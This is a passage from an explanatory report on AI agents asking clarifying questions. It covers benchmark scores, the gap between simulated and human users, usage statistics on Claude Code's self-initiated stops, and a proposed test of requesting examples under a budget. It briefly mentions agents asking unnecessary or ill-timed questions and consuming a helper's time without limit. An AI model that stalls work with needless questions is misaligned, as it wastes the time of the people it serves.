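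In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, with 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 63, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60, and the lowest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, passed 39. With two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured how much the questions helped:

| What the agent knew | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the initial request and files | 6% | 5% |
| Also the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
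| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed 62% of the gap for the first model and 52% for the second. The agents could have closed more of it, since they were free to ask more questions, but they ended the conversation with an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements fully explained, depending on the model. They also misunderstood a few of the answers, wrongly describing 3% to 6% of the requirements that had been fully explained to them.

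Both models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they programmed. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26 tasks instead of 49, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13 instead of 39. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The robot programmer in *ACE-CaP-0* did better when it could request help than when it got everything upfront, though each condition had only one development run. The two results are compatible because a client can state requirements before any work begins, but an agent programming a robot may not know what to ask until the robot has missed the socket.

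The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would ask on its own initiative, because the instructions tell the agent to clarify important details. It also doesn't count the client's time against the agent. *ClarEval* (2026), another coding benchmark, penalises redundant questions.

### Do simulated users answer like people?

Most of these results depend on simulated users. In the software tasks, a language model played the client. The same model, acting separately as a supervisor, checked each of the client's replies and asked for corrections before the agent saw it. Few real clients check their answers so carefully.

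Tang and colleagues compared their simulated operator with people. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator on 22 of the planning tasks. They could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan, so they could answer as readily as someone who knew the job. After a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, saying only that the plan was wrong or giving a hint. A language model with a simple prompt left out the fact in 7% of such replies, which made wrong plans much easier to correct.

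The team then calibrated the simulation. For each turn, a program uses rates from the human sessions to decide how to respond, such as by rejecting a plan without explanation or limiting the reply to one fact. A language model then selects the facts that the agent's question is literally about and writes a reply of typical human length, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

| | People | Simple simulation | Calibrated simulation |
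|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Best possible final plan | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average loss of final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The calibrated simulation clearly writes more like the participants, but there is less evidence that it scores agents more accurately. Its average loss is closer to the human result, but its share of best possible plans is further away, and with 22 tasks such differences could be due to chance. The comparison of replies also includes the people whose sessions set the rates, which favours the calibrated version. The participants were playing a role, and an owner with €400 of their own at stake might explain more or get annoyed sooner.

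Larger studies have found similar differences in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers on 165 tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most simulated customers made the agent's work easier, as they tended to give more details at once and complain less than people did. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. In a small trial, a prompt telling a model about these differences made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

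In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also had people in four countries do some of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group, so an average over all users can hide that the agent serves some of them badly.

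We can't correct for these errors by subtracting a few points, because they go in both directions. In the planning tasks, 49% of first plans were unworkable with the simple simulation but only 33% with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. The hardest tasks may have looked too hard partly by chance, since the researchers selected them for having been failed five times in a row by an agent with a simulated customer.

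Simulated users can also be too well informed. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user knows exactly what it meant and answers in one sentence. In *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), the simulated user's first answer may be incomplete, out of date or contradictory, and some information is never available. This tests whether an agent checks the answers it gets, but setting realistic rates for such mistakes would require data from people.

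A simulated user's choices don't always match people's. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a simulated traveller accepted every useful change to its original request and rejected every decoy. In two scenarios about paying more for a better trip, people accepted the useful changes in 15 of 20 cases and rejected the decoys in 19 of 20. The simulation was a good guide to people's choices in those scenarios, but it was more consistent than they were.

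### How often agents in use stop to ask

Records of everyday use avoid the problem of simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic puts these rates at 16.4% and 7.1% of turns.

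Claude also sorted samples of these events by reason. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for passwords or other access in 12% and to get approval in 11%. So counting all stops would greatly overstate how often it asks about unclear instructions.

The agent asks more when the work is harder, but the figures don't measure whether it asks the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. The interruptions may be more revealing, because in 32% of them people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in some of these cases Claude Code perhaps should have asked first. A developer could examine a sample of these interruptions to check whether the agent had any sign that something was missing.

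Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. It found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, but it didn't count questions.

### A test for requesting examples

The benchmarks above cover questions that people answer in words, but none tests whether an agent can request a useful example. Developers could set aside some of the training tasks suggested earlier as a test, because in each one a hidden example would show which of several rules is correct. They would also need to add decoys and a second version of each task in which the agent already has that example and should carry on without asking.

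The agent should have a fixed limit on how much of the teacher's time it can use, such as ten minutes. Time spent switching to the request, reading it and answering it all counts toward the limit. Without a limit, the agent could ask the teacher for every reply ever sent.

Suppose the assistant starts with the owner's two replies, and the tester holds back 20 others. One of them refuses a large, late refund and explains why, which settles the rule. The budget covers three replies. In this invented example, the assistant gets 60% of new customers right without the decisive reply and 95% if it receives only that one. The tester compares five conditions:

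| Condition | What the assistant receives | New customers it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| No requests | Nothing more | 60% |
| Random requests | Three replies picked at random | 65% |
| Its own requests | Whatever the teacher sends in response | 86% |
| Everything upfront | All 20 replies | 90% |
| Oracle | The decisive reply | 95% |

Random requests have a 15% chance of including the decisive reply, so they raise the score only slightly. The oracle always knows what to request. Together they give a scale for the assistant's choices:

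share of the possible gain = (agent − random) / (oracle − random) = (86 − 65) / (95 − 65) = 70%

Giving the assistant everything upfront ignores the budget but shows how well it can learn from the examples when it doesn't have to ask. Its score may be lower than the oracle's because it has to notice the decisive reply among 20.

The tester can see what went wrong from the record of each attempt. If the assistant never asks about a large refund, it has chosen the wrong case. If it asks about one but the owner sends a reply about €90, it probably worded the question badly. If it receives the decisive reply and still treats new customers wrongly, it needs to get better at learning from examples. As in the planning tasks, the tester should score the assistant before it gets any feedback on the new customers.

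Each condition needs several independent training or development runs. Suppose the final score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With one run per condition, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 21 points, so a 20-point lead could easily be luck. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to about 7 points. Testing one finished assistant on thousands of customers wouldn't reduce the variation between runs, because all the results would come from the same run.

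Human teachers should take part in a subset of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing a subset that covers every domain and includes both easier and harder tasks, then checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. The teachers should come from different backgrounds, and none should have helped calibrate the simulated teacher.

The tester also needs people to measure how much effort requests take. INQUIRE used effort values chosen by hand and a simulated teacher that always gave the best possible answer. Running a subset of the tasks with people would show how long a written reply takes, how often people send the wrong example and how many requests they ignore. The tester can then put these figures into the simulated teacher and repeat the larger test. If the agents still rank differently with people, the human result should count for more, even though it comes from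 fewer tasks.
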